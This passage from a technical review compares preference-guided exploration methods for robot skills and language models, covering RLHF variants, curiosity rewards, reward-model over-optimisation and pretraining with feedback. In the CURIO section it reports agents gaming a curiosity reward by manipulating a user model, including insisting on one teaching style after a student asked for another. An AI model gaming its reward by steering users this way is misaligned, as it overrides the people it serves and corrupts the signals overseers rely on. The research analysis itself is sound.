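The four numbers capture how the labellers differ. The program doesn't calculate what they share separately, but it remains in every skill because each skill reflects the preferences of someone who avoids hazards. A policy that can act only through these skills should therefore be safe on the new task too. SRSD also gives its policy an input that specifies the kind of behaviour, but the labeller supplies that input, while here the program infers it.

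Lin and Brown tested two versions, Safe-VPL and Safe-CPL, in six simulated environments with three random seeds. They scaled the task reward so that a method with access to the true safety reward scores 1, and scaled the safety cost so that an agent trained on only the task reward scores 1.

| Method | Task reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Sum of task reward and one reward model, equal weights | 0.82 | 0.05 |
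| Safe-VPL | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Safe-CPL | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| Sum of task reward and a model trained on safety comparisons only | 1.04 | 0.01 |

On average, both versions removed nearly all of the safety cost. The equally weighted sum also removed most of it, but its main weakness was poorer task performance. The sum did worse when one goal had ten times as much data as each of the others, whereas Safe-VPL and Safe-CPL hardly changed. In one difficult case, the environment with the corners, where the hazards move to new places in every episode, Safe-VPL had a higher cost (0.17) than the sum (0.10).

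The last row of the table is the most relevant to HaSD. When the simulated labellers judged only safety, adding the two rewards worked better than Safe-VPL or Safe-CPL. Much of the difficulty therefore came from comparisons that mixed several wishes, and the more elaborate method may be unnecessary if labellers can answer a separate question about safety. COLLIE's "bad" label can serve as that kind of question.

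The experiments don't meet the proof's condition on K. With rewards of up to 1 per step and segments of 64 steps, K would have to exceed 128, but the researchers set it to 10 because larger values hampered exploration. A simulated labeller could therefore prefer an unsafe clip that made enough progress towards the goal. The low costs in the experiments suggest that this rarely mattered, but the theorem doesn't guarantee them when K is this small.

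The method also needs far more data than SRSD or COLLIE. Each goal had 5,000 sets of 16 comparisons, or 80,000 comparisons, and each environment had two or four goals. At 900 comparisons an hour, one person would need 89 hours per goal. Lin and Brown intend the method for comparisons that many people have already made, so that new tasks need no further labels. The method learns from recorded behaviour, and half of the training that produced the recordings used the true safety reward. An agent that is still exploring would have far fewer examples of safe success to learn from.

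Lin and Brown also ran a small test on a language-style task, in which a program chose between two prepared responses, some of them harmful. Their method never chose a harmful response when it could avoid one, but it earned less task reward (0.75) than a program trained on that reward alone (0.95).

All of this depends on labellers agreeing about safety. When the researchers reversed some of the answers at random, safety deteriorated but task performance hardly changed, so someone watching only the task reward would have missed the problem. Lin and Brown acknowledge that real crowds may disagree and that some people may deliberately give wrong answers.

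## Curiosity added to preference training of language models: CD-RLHF

HaSD and COLLIE start with an agent that explores and use people's judgements to steer it. Language model researchers also sum an exploration reward and a preference reward, but their main objective is the preference reward. They add the exploration reward because preference training makes a model's answers too uniform.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a language model in three stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers. In the second, a reward model learns from comparisons between pairs of answers, using the Bradley–Terry loss. In the third, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores each finished answer, and an algorithm such as PPO adjusts the language model to raise that score. Training also subtracts a penalty from the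 score, which grows as the model's word choices drift from those of the fine-tuned model.

If one summary of a text scores 2.0 and an equally accurate one scores 1.9, the model gets the most reward by always writing the first. In *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025) had four models write ten summaries of each of many posts. RLHF lowered the models' scores by 36% to 67% on a measure of how rarely the ten summaries repeat each other's phrases. Their method, CD-RLHF, is meant to restore some of this variety by adding a reward for novelty.

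### Novelty in a growing text

When an agent writes text, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far. An action adds one token, which is a word or a piece of a word, to the end of that text, and the result is the next state.

CD-RLHF measures novelty by how badly a small neural network predicts the next state. The fine-tuned model, which no longer changes, turns the text so far into a list of numbers, and an encoder φ (unrelated to METRA's φ) converts these into features. A second network, f, receives the features of the current state s and the chosen token a, and predicts the features of the next state s′. The exploration reward is half the length of the error:

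r_int = 0 if a is the most likely token, and ½‖f(φ(s), a) − φ(s′)‖ otherwise

If f predicts (0.5, 0.2) and the actual features are (0.9, 0.5), the error is (0.4, 0.3). The reward is the squared length of this error, 0.5² = 0.25. Both networks keep training on these errors, so a phrase that the model uses often becomes predictable and gets a smaller reward.

Adding a token to a text involves no chance, so the network could in principle learn to predict the result exactly, which it could not do with the random digits in Viteri and colleagues' example. But there are so many possible texts that strange ones may stay hard to predict throughout training.

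The model gets no novelty reward when it picks its most probable token. Sun and colleagues reason that a context with only one sensible continuation isn't worth exploring. After "The capital of France is", a competent model will normally write "Paris" and get no novelty reward. In their experiments, about 20% of tokens qualified for the reward. However, the rule depends on the chosen token and not on the context, so "Lyon" would also qualify. Only the preference reward and the drift penalty discourage that mistake.

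The total reward for a token is

r = r_ext + η · r_int

where r_ext contains the drift penalty and, at the end of the answer, the reward model's score. The weight η does the reverse of α in HaSD, because raising it makes preferences count for less. Sun and colleagues set it between 0.04 and 0.08, since the novelty rewards were much larger than the others.

CD-RLHF also standardises the novelty rewards within each answer by subtracting the mean and dividing by the variance. If the program applies this formula to every token, the novelty rewards in an answer add up to zero, so a novel answer receives no more in total than a dull one. The reward then only shifts credit from some tokens to others. The formula would also cancel the intended effect of boredom, because the standardised rewards would double if all the prediction errors halved during training.

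### How much variety came back

The experiments used two versions of Google's Gemma model and two of Meta's Llama 3.2, with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. In one task, the models summarised Reddit posts, and the preferences came from people who had compared summaries. In the other, UltraFeedback, the models followed general instructions, and the preferences came from GPT-4's scores. The researchers used 40% of the data for the reward model, or about 37,000 comparisons in the summary task, whereas HaSD's largest limited budget was 1,400 comparisons.

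The table shows how much the wording varies across ten answers to the same prompt (higher means more varied), and the average score from the reward model.

| Task and model | Variety, fine-tuned only | Variety, RLHF | Variety, CD-RLHF | Score, RLHF | Score, CD-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Gemma 2B | 0.404 | 0.213 | 0.284 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Summaries, Gemma 7B | 0.358 | 0.118 | 0.136 | 2.02 | 2.02 |
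| Summaries, Llama 1B | 0.367 | 0.172 | 0.242 | 1.14 | 1.17 |
| Summaries, Llama 3B | 0.354 | 0.228 | 0.292 | 3.33 | 3.49 |
| Instructions, Gemma 2B | 0.186 | 0.169 | 0.190 | −1.01 | −0.90 |
| Instructions, Gemma 7B | 0.215 | 0.235 | 0.265 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Instructions, Llama 1B | 0.206 | 0.168 | 0.183 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Instructions, Llama 3B | 0.197 | 0.181 | 0.222 | 1.35 | 1.43 |

CD-RLHF produced more varied wording than RLHF in all eight cases. For summaries, it recovered 8% to 51% of the variety in wording that RLHF had removed. It recovered less of the variety in meaning, 6% to 18%, measured by comparing the answers' sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). This is partly expected, because accurate summaries of the same post should mean much the same thing. On the instruction task, CD-RLHF recovered 17% to 48% of the variety in meaning.

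GPT-4 and human judges also compared sets of answers for diversity. GPT-4 chose CD-RLHF's summaries for 46% to 58% of the posts, depending on the model, and CD-RLHF's answers to instructions 62% of the time on average. The human judges favoured CD-RLHF for every model, but they judged only 25 prompts per task, and their guidelines were about variety of structure and paraphrasing.

Two further tests with the smaller Gemma model support withholding the curiosity reward from most tokens. Giving it for every token left diversity about the same and lowered the reward model's score from 0.95 to 0.88. Withholding it from the ten most likely tokens, instead of only the most likely one, kept about two-thirds of the gain in wording variety.

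### A reward model that gets no new comparisons

Judging by the table, the added variety barely reduced quality. The reward model's score fell by at most 0.03 and rose in five cases. But the same reward model guided the training, so if it scores some kinds of novel text too highly, the evaluation has the same bias.

In the work on robot skills, labellers can correct the reward model while the agent explores. In CD-RLHF, as in Motif, the reward model is finished before exploration starts. The novelty reward pushes the language model towards text that the comparisons are less likely to have covered, and nobody labels this new text. The drift penalty limits how far the language model can move from its original behaviour, but it penalises good changes as well as bad ones.

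One of the paper's examples illustrates the risk. A 23-year-old with a degree in linguistics asks on Reddit whether to borrow money to study speech language pathology. One CD-RLHF summary describes the writer as interested in "SPEECH/PHARM/PEDIATRIC psychology", and another describes the writer as a woman, which the post doesn't mention. Sun and colleagues cite the first summary as an example of the additional detail that makes the output more diverse. A single example can't show how often CD-RLHF invents details or whether RLHF does so less often, and the paper doesn't measure factual accuracy.

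Results on MT-Bench, a set of questions from outside the training data, are more reassuring. GPT-4 gave CD-RLHF higher overall scores than RLHF for all four models, with gains of 0.10 to 0.47 on a ten-point scale. This check doesn't rely on the trained reward model, though GPT-4 had also supplied the preferences for these models.

### Curiosity about the user

In a conversation, a language model can also explore the person it is talking to. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, treat the user's type, such as a preferred way of learning, as a hidden fact about the environment. Their method, CURIO, needs four models: the agent, a simulated user, a reward model that scores the whole conversation, and a user model. After each exchange, the user model gives the probability b(u) that the user is of type u. One version of the exploration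 reward is

r_int = γ · b_new(u*) − b_old(u*)

where u* is the user's true type and γ is the discount factor. Suppose there are eight types and, ignoring the discount, the probability of the right one rises from 0.125 to 0.5 and then to 0.9. The agent earns 0.375 and 0.4 for the two exchanges, and nothing for further ones that leave the probability at 0.9. As with METRA's reward for distance, only the overall change counts. A second version pays the amount by which b_new(u*) exceeds chance after every exchange. At 0.9, each further exchange earns another 0.775, and agents did learn to drag out the conversation.

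Rewarding the change in a quantity is a form of potential-based reward shaping. By a known theorem, it leaves the best policy unchanged, so in theory CURIO doesn't face HaSD's trade-off between two objectives. The extra reward can still help, because the main reward arrives only when the conversation ends and gives little indication of which early questions were useful. For conversations of limited length, however, the theorem holds only if the program subtracts the reward for the final belief. Otherwise the agent keeps a separate incentive to identify its user.

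In the first experiment, the agent had to recommend one of eight exercise strategies. A fixed rule determined the correct strategy from the simulated user's 20 attributes, such as personality and health. The agent chose correctly in 54% of conversations after fine-tuning, 68.5% after ordinary multi-turn training and 87.5% with the reward above. Four other versions of the reward reached between 82% and 86%. With 200 test conversations, the small differences between versions could be chance, but the lead over ordinary training is too large to be chance. The test users were new, and ordinary training had overfitted to the users seen in training.

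In the second experiment, the agent taught students who preferred either stories or hands-on activities. This was harder for CURIO because the main reward model scored only the general quality of the conversation, without taking the student's preference into account. Google's Gemini model then compared CURIO's conversations with those from ordinary training.

| CURIO rewards the agent for | Wins on personalisation | Wins on quality |
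|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true type | 92% | 13% |
| Change in that probability | 57% | 28% |
| Change in its logarithm | 76% | 54% |
| Change in certainty, right or wrong | 48% | 35% |
| Information gain | 7% | 1% |

Only the logarithmic version did better on both measures, and its lead on quality was small. The quality comparison somewhat favours ordinary training, because the judge used the same instructions that had produced the reward model's training data.

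The last two rows of the table show how an agent can increase its curiosity reward by influencing the user model's beliefs. A reward for certainty is just as high when the user model is certain of the wrong type. Some agents insisted on hands-on teaching even after the student had asked for stories, which made the user model more confident that the student preferred hands-on teaching. Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior". Information gain rewards any large change in belief, so agents learned to make the user model's predictions swing sharply from one exchange to the next. Viteri and colleagues' proof in favour of information gain applies to an agent that updates its beliefs correctly, whereas CURIO's beliefs come from a language model that the agent can mislead.

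Rewarding the probability of the true type prevents this, but only if the true type is available during training. That was easy here because all users, in both training and testing, were simulated and had fixed traits.

### Exploring what the answers keep missing

CD-RLHF rewards an unusual token whether or not it could improve the answer. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RISE-RL*, aim exploration at specific failings instead. They replace the single preference score with a rubric, a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria for each prompt. During the early part of training, the program does the following for each prompt:

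1. The model writes eight answers, and another language model checks them against the rubric. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets.
2. The program multiplies each criterion's weight by the number of answers that missed it. A criterion of weight 5 that six answers missed gets 30, and so ranks above one of weight 10 that two answers missed. The program adds the top five criteria to the prompt.
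3. The model writes eight more answers with these hints. The program keeps only those that score above the average of the first eight on the whole rubric.
4. The model learns to write the kept answers from the original prompt, without the hints, while ordinary reinforcement learning continues on the first eight.

In step 4, the loss for a token with probability p is −log[p / (p + 0.1)]. This loss pushes up the token's log probability with a strength of 0.1 / (p + 0.1), which is 0.91 for a token at 1% and 0.10 for one at 90%. Like CD-RLHF, RISE-RL therefore concentrates on tokens the model would rarely choose, but it does so only within answers that have already scored better.

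The hints stop once the hinted answers' lead over the other answers levels off. In one writing run, this happened after 80 of 280 training steps. In a run that kept the hints, the writing score later fell 2.8 points below its peak.

The researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 4 and 14 billion parameters and tested them without hints on eight benchmarks in writing, chat, health and science. The smaller model averaged 57.5 with RISE-RL and 56.2 with ordinary training on the same rubrics, while the larger one averaged 70.5 and 67.2. On a creative-writing benchmark, the larger model scored 64.9 both before and after ordinary training, and 71.0 after RISE-RL. In a separate test of creative writing, the smaller model's answers were 5.8% more diverse than before training, so its higher rubric scores did not come with the usual loss of variety.

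Some of the gain comes from additional computation. For the smaller model on writing, RISE-RL led ordinary training by 2.3 points after the same number of steps, but by 1.2 points when ordinary training ran for about as long as RISE-RL. Hou and colleagues repeated each evaluation three times, which measures the variation between tests of one trained model but not between training runs.

Rubric scores can be wrong for novel text, just as reward model scores can. The grader is a language model, and the rubrics come from RubricHub, an automatically generated dataset, so no person judged the answers during training. Two of the benchmarks are less exposed to this problem because they are multiple-choice tests with known answers. The larger model improved on both, from 78.2% to 81.6% on medical questions and from 56.0% to 59.6% on graduate-level science.

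### Exploring to need fewer comparisons

In CD-RLHF, CURIO and RISE-RL, the source of the preference score is fixed before exploration begins. Exploration can also make new comparisons more informative, as it does in PEBBLE and RUNE. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) applies this idea to language models with a method called XPO. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. In online DPO, the model keeps generating new answers and receives new comparisons of them.

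Online training alone may explore too little. If a good kind of answer has a probability of one in a million, the model will on average write a million answers before a labeller can compare one of that kind. XPO makes a one-line change to DPO, adding a bonus to the objective that encourages answers the initial model would hardly ever produce. The paper proves that XPO is sample-efficient and approaches the best possible policy under certain conditions on the problem. Unlike earlier guarantees, this one holds even if the initial model explores poorly.

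The proof gives reason to expect that deliberate exploration can reduce the number of comparisons needed, but it doesn't establish the size of the reduction for a given model. In a small proof-of-concept experiment, XPO matched other versions of DPO with significantly less preference data. Other researchers proposed similar bonuses for DPO in 2024, some without a guarantee on the number of comparisons. CD-RLHF can't save comparisons this way because it collects them all before exploration starts.

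## Aligning during training compared with filtering afterwards

HaSD, SRSD and COLLIE use people's judgements to change what an agent learns, whereas post-hoc filtering uses them only to choose among behaviours the agent has already learned. Hussonnois and colleagues claim that HaSD avoids the inefficiency of exploring unwanted skills. If they are right, HaSD should produce a better set of acceptable skills than filtering does with the same amount of training and the same number of judgements. None of the experiments on HaSD, SRSD or FoG tests this prediction.

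Aligning during training and filtering afterwards can differ in how many steps the agent trains for, how many judgements people have to make, how much harm the agent does while it learns, and how many wanted behaviours it never learns. Filtering can do well on some of these measures and badly on others.

### Training steps and labels

Suppose people would reject 70% of an agent's skills, roughly the share of episodes in which METRA's cheetah flipped. To get 100 acceptable skills, they would have to sample about 334 (100/0.3). Filtering these would take little simulation or labelling time. Running each skill for a 200-step episode would take 66,800 steps, less than 1% of the 10 million steps for which HaSD's Ant trained. One person could judge all 334 in about 15 minutes at 2.7 seconds per clip, the pace at which SRSD's designers labelled paths in a room.

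The largest waste from filtering afterwards could be in the training itself. If the agent practises all its skills equally often, it spends 70% of its steps on skills that people later discard, which would be about 50 hours of a 72-hour run with the Ant.

The table shows the same calculation for higher rejection rates. Hussonnois and colleagues found that, with random sampling, 85% of SRSD's clips were irrelevant on the four-legged robot and 98% on the hopper. Those figures are for clips, not whole skills, but they give an idea of how rare wanted behaviour can be.

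| Share rejected | Skills to sample for 100 acceptable ones | Steps to run them | Time to judge them | Training steps spent on rejected skills, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 334 | 66,800 | 15 minutes | 7.0 of 10 million |
| 85% | 667 | 133,400 | 30 minutes | 8.5 of 10 million |
| 98% | 5,000 | 1,000,000 | 3 hours 45 minutes | 9.8 of 10 million |

The last column is an upper bound on what guidance could save. LSD and METRA train one network for all skills, so a cheetah that practises rolling may also learn to push off the ground and control its legs, which it needs for running. Without the rolling, it might need more running practice. Guided methods also begin with a period of free exploration. COLLIE's Ant trains without guidance for the first 20% of its run, so if 70% of its behaviour is unwanted, guidance can save at most 0.8 × 70%, or 56%, of the training steps.

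### Harm and missing behaviours

Filtering can't reduce harm during training, because people judge the skills after the agent has practised them. If a cheetah flips in 70% of 10,000 practice episodes, it flips at least 7,000 times. In a simulator those flips only use computing time, but they could wreck a real robot long before it finished training. Guidance should reduce the number of flips, but the HaSD experiments did not measure by how much.

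If one skill in 100 is of the wanted kind, a sample of 334 skills has a 97% chance of containing at least one. If one in 1,000 is, the chance drops to 28%. A behaviour that the agent never learned is harder to deal with, because no sample will contain it, however large.

LSD's skills show how such gaps can arise. LSD rewards travelling straight along z, so in a room with hazards, many skills cross one. People can only discard those skills, not change their paths, and perhaps no remaining skill reaches the ground behind the hazard. HaSD can reward the agent for going around. This advantage is not certain, because even with a perfect guidance score, COLLIE's skills left the area directly behind each hole unexplored.

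Guidance can also cause an agent to miss skills. If an early reward model scores an unfamiliar gait too low, the agent may stop practising it before the labeller has seen enough of it to correct the score. An unguided agent would not drop the gait for this reason, so people could still find it when they review the finished skills.

### The case for filtering

Filtering lets people judge the finished skills, whereas HaSD's last labelling session for the Ant comes 6% of the way through training. Reviewers waste no answers on early twitching and need only one session instead of ten. If there are few enough skills, they can judge every one directly, without a reward model. However, a single clip doesn't show how a skill will behave from a different starting position, so an important skill would need more than one clip.

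Several users can also filter the same set of skills differently. One might discard every roll, while another keeps the rolls and discards fast running. With guidance, each user would normally need a separate run. If guidance achieved its largest possible saving in the 70% example, a guided run would take 30% as many steps as an unguided one. Three guided runs would then take 90% as many steps as a single unguided run, and four would take 120%. With four or more users, exploring once and filtering separately for each user would therefore take less training.

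α-HaSD, the version of HaSD with an adjustable trade-off weight, lets users share one guided run. But they can only choose how much a single set of preferences counts. They cannot replace those preferences with their own.

Filtering also prevents the agent from learning to exploit errors in the preference reward, because the agent never trains on that reward. But those errors can still cause a program that uses the reward to select skills to choose the wrong ones.

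### Selecting with a reward model and training on it

Suppose a skill's learned score equals its true quality plus an unrelated random error, and the quality and error each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Many of the highest-scoring skills will then have large positive errors. On average, a skill that scores 2 above the mean is only 1 above the mean in true quality. Keeping the top 30% of skills would raise the average true quality by 1.16 if the scores were perfect, but with these errors it would raise it by only 0.82.

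In this example, stricter selection always helps, though less than the scores suggest. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that optimising against real reward models can eventually make answers worse. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a simulated labeller and trained smaller reward models on its comparisons. They then used the smaller models to improve a language model's answers in two ways. Best-of-n sampling, a kind of filtering, generates n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score from the smaller reward model. Reinforcement learning changes the language model so that its answers score higher. With both methods, the true score, given by the simulated labeller, rose at first and then fell as optimisation continued, a decline called over-optimisation.

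To measure how far a method had moved from the original language model, the researchers used the KL divergence. It is 0 if every answer is as likely as before, and it grows as the probabilities change. If d is its square root, the true score relative to the starting point is approximately

best-of-n: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

where a and b are constants that the researchers fitted separately for each method. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the best-of-n score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and is back at 0 when d = 5. The divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so this peak corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers.

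A filter that rejects 70% of skills is much milder than choosing the best of 1,000 answers. Keeping a fraction f of what the agent does gives a divergence of log(1/f), which is 1.20 for f = 0.3, compared with 5.9 for the best of 1,000. Over-optimisation is therefore unlikely to be the main problem for this filter, unless its reward model is poor to begin with. It would be a greater risk for a filter that keeps one skill in 1,000.

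Reinforcement learning reached a higher peak true score than best-of-n, so these results do not show that filtering produces better behaviour than training. Initially, though, reinforcement learning had to raise the learned score further to achieve the same true score. It also used far more KL divergence, so Gao and colleagues warn against using that measure to compare the two methods. In their tests, penalising the language model for drifting had much the same effect on the true score as stopping early. Someone who trains on a fixed reward model therefore still has to decide when to stop, and can't use the learned score to identify the right moment.

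More comparisons led to higher true scores and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models predicted the labeller's choices little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but repeating the same ones four times in training did not. HaSD got useful results from 1,400 comparisons in a room described by two coordinates, so the number needed depends heavily on the task.

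Unlike in guided exploration, the reward models in these experiments received no new comparisons once optimisation began. Continued labelling should delay the decline, but HaSD and SRSD stop labelling early, so the agent optimises a fixed reward model for most of its training.

### How much improvement the comparisons can support

In September 2026, a theoretical result connected the number of comparisons to the amount of optimisation they can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, consider a large collection of possible answers whose true rewards are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they prove that the average true reward can rise by no more than

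σ√(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the fraction of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The part with M has a simple explanation. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and because the rewards are independent, they reveal nothing about any other answer. At best, one can pick the highest-reward answer among those compared, and the expected maximum of n draws from a bell curve grows only about as fast as √(2 log n).

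For 1,400 comparisons and p = 1, the logarithm is 7.9. A filter that keeps 30% of behaviours has K = 1.2, which is much smaller, so K sets the limit. In this model, a stricter filter would raise that limit, but more labels would not. However, robot skills fit the model poorly because two similar gaits have similar rewards, so comparisons involving one gait also give information about the other.

The researchers then tested how the results depend on M. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the simulated labeller and trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They evaluated the results on 128 new prompts, each with 8,192 prepared answers. The highest true score that best-of-n reached grew roughly in line with √log M, which increases by only 40% as M rises from 600 to 300,000. Growth in proportion to √M or M fitted much worse. For the smallest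 reward model, log M fitted almost as well as √log M, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. The trend also held when the labeller gave noisy answers, about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones.

Aouad and colleagues obtained nearly the same results with exponential tilting, an idealised form of reinforcement learning. It gives each of the 8,192 prepared answers a probability that increases with its learned score. Tilting cannot produce an answer outside that set, so in this respect it is more like a soft filter than like training an agent, which can reach situations that no labeller has compared. The researchers did not train a policy, so their results don't explain why reinforcement learning reached the higher peak in the 2022 experiments.

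The proof also assumes that whoever chooses the pairs has no information about the rewards. Feedback during exploration breaks this assumption. As the agent moves towards preferred behaviour, the labeller sees more of that behaviour and can make finer distinctions within it. If those later comparisons are more useful than comparisons of random behaviour, guidance could achieve more with the same number of labels than the formula allows. Aouad and colleagues leave this case to future work.

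### The missing baseline

The HaSD experiments compare guided skills with all the skills LSD learned, including those any user would discard. HaSD's lower hazard cost in the goal-reaching test therefore doesn't show that guidance was necessary. The researchers could have scored LSD's skills with HaSD's learned reward model and removed the worst before the comparison.

The FoG experiments have the same gap. Yang and colleagues trained all agents on a task for the same number of steps, but a fair comparison also needs a filtered version of METRA, which is not among their six baselines. They could add one without further training by sampling METRA's skills, using CLIP to discard those that flip, and measuring how much ground the rest cover. If the remaining skills make the cheetah run in both directions, a filter would have been enough to get a cheetah that runs without flipping, but if they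 hardly move it, the cheetah learned something with FoG that it had not learned with METRA.

SRSD's tests come closest to including a filter, because the program selects each method's best skill before further training. SRSD's best skills still tended to beat those of the unguided methods. The selection used the task's true reward, which helped the unguided methods because it is more reliable than a reward learned from a few labels. However, the program could try very few skills. If a trial lasts 1,000 steps, the usual length of an episode with these robots, the 4,000 steps available allow only four attempts. The chance that at least one of the four skills is acceptable is 76% if 30% of all skills are acceptable, but only 8% if 2% are. A filter that could search through several hundred skills would be a stronger baseline.

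A fair test could use HaSD's round room, with one million steps and 1,280 comparisons for each of four versions:

- **HaSD** as published, with all the comparisons used for guidance.
- **LSD filtered with HaSD's reward model.** This would show whether training on the reward model achieves more than selecting with it.
- **LSD filtered with its own labels.** The labeller compares clips of LSD's finished skills, and a new reward model learns from the answers. This would show whether comparisons are worth more during training or afterwards.
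- **A mixture**, with half of the comparisons used to guide HaSD and the other half to filter its finished skills.

The steps used to test skills should count towards the million-step budget. Testing 2,000 skills for 75 steps each takes 150,000 steps, which would leave 850,000 for training. The final sets should also contain equal numbers of skills, because a larger set tends to cover more ground. If 30% of LSD's 2,000 skills pass the filter, the comparison should use 600 skills from each version.

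The researchers should measure how well aligned the skills are by the labeller's true reward, since a filter will always look good by the score it selected on. They should also count hazard entries from the first training step onwards, which would directly measure the harm avoided for the first time. Five runs per version might be too few, because the outcome may depend on chance differences in what LSD learns.

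If filtered LSD covered as much safe area as HaSD, preference feedback during training would be worthwhile mainly where training is expensive or mistakes cause real damage. If HaSD reached the area behind the hazards and filtered LSD did not, feedback during training would have taught routes that filtering could not provide.

The test would also need a second environment, because the round room is easy to explore. On the car, Doggo and Ant, LSD hardly moved, so a filter would have almost nothing useful to choose from. HaSD would probably do better than filtering on those robots, but partly because its simulated labeller rewarded distance. A rolling cheetah would be a better choice, since METRA does learn to cover ground with it.

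### Selecting from recorded behaviour: SkiP

Wang, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Skill Preferences*, did test a form of filtering, on recordings instead of an exploring agent's own skills. Their method, SkiP, starts from 1,202 recordings of a simulated robot arm in a kitchen. Half show an expert doing things like opening a microwave, and half show random movements. SkiP works in three stages:

1. **Label.** A simulated labeller marks 120 of the recordings as preferred or not preferred, and a classifier learns to predict the label.
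2. **Extract skills.** A neural network learns to compress sequences of ten actions into a skill z and to turn z back into actions. The program multiplies each recording's contribution to training by P, the classifier's estimate of the probability that the labeller would prefer it.
3. **Use the skills.** A new policy learns a task by choosing among the skills. It trains on a preference reward learned from comparisons, as in PEBBLE. Most tasks required between 300 and 1,000 labels at this stage.

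With labels in both stages, the arm solved most of six kitchen tasks, some of which required three actions in a row. On five of the six, it eventually matched a method that had only expert recordings and the true reward. Without the 120 labels, it learned its skills from a half-random collection and solved none, even with comparisons in the final stage.

The labels were unusually easy to give and to learn from, because the classifier only had to tell purposeful movement from random movement. Good behaviour was also plentiful. If the classifier gives expert recordings a P of 0.95 and random ones 0.05, expert behaviour receives 95% of the total weight. If only 2% of the recordings were good, as with the relevant clips on SRSD's hopper, the same classifier would give good behaviour 28% of the weight, and 120 labels would include only two or three good examples.

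Wang and colleagues did not compare SkiP with an agent that people guided while it explored. Their experiment shows that a few labels can make a mixed collection of recordings usable if the wanted behaviour is already common in it. An agent that explores without guidance may not produce recordings in which that behaviour is common.

### Early and late feedback in language models

Research on language models compares early and late feedback more directly. A language model normally begins with pretraining, learning to predict the next token in a large collection of text, including text nobody would want it to imitate. Developers then fine-tune it to behave better. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested whether it is better to use feedback from the start.

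The most successful method tested was conditional training. A program scores every sentence or line of code in the training text and puts a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model learns to predict both kinds of text. When the model is used, the prompt starts with the "good" marker, so the model continues with the kind of text that followed this marker in training. It can thus learn from bad text without imitating it.

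The researchers aimed for text that isn't offensive, text without personal information, and Python code that follows a standard style guide. An offensive-language classifier gave text from a normally pretrained model an average toxicity score of 0.0141, compared with 0.0011 for text from a model that used conditional training from the start.

The comparison with late feedback used models that were pretrained normally on 50% or 90% of the training text and received feedback only for the remainder. Every model processed about 3.3 billion tokens in total. The model with feedback throughout scored 0.0013 on personal information (lower is better), compared with 0.0018 for feedback on the last half and 0.0023 for feedback on the last tenth. Early feedback also made models more resistant to prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. The model with early feedback leaked as much personal information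 after ten rounds of increasingly effective prompts as a fine-tuned model did after one. The advantage of early feedback was less clear for coding style.

But the models with early feedback also received more of it. One model learned from scores for all 3.3 billion tokens, while the others learned from scores for half or a tenth of them. Korbak and colleagues conclude that alignment depends closely on the quantity of feedback. The experiment matched training steps but not the number of labels. Isolating the effect of timing would require giving two models the same number of scored tokens, one early in training and the other late. A fair test of HaSD would have to match both training steps and labels.

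The models were also small, with 124 million parameters each, and the same automatic scorers provided the feedback and evaluated the results. The models did not explore. They learned from text that existed before training began, whereas a robot produces its own experience. The researchers also tried fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, but left it out because its results were not competitive.

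Another method in the study discarded low-scoring documents before pretraining. The resulting models behaved nearly as well as those from conditional training, and better on coding style. On two of the three tasks, however, this method reduced general ability more than any other, so the bad documents evidently contained something worth learning. If the same is true of robots, a cheetah may learn something about running from rolling, and a guided agent that never rolls would save less than 70% of its training. Among the skill-discovery methods, α-HaSD is the closest counterpart to conditional training. Its agent practises both with and without regard for preferences, and the user then chooses between the two with an input.

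Later work has continued to move alignment into pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic documents to the usual training text and does not appear to require filtering the rest. The researchers found that this improved the model's behaviour, only marginally affected its general abilities, and complemented later training. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) argues that safety training done only after pretraining may change a model's behaviour without much changing its underlying capabilities. It regularly inserts reflections about safety into the pretraining text, on the view that removing or rewriting unsafe text is not enough.

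If early and late alignment also complement each other in robots, the mixture in the proposed test may do better than guidance or filtering alone. Guidance would make acceptable skills more common, so the agent would waste less training and the filter would have more acceptable skills to choose from. The filter would then use the labels saved for the end to remove unwanted skills that appeared after the guidance sessions.
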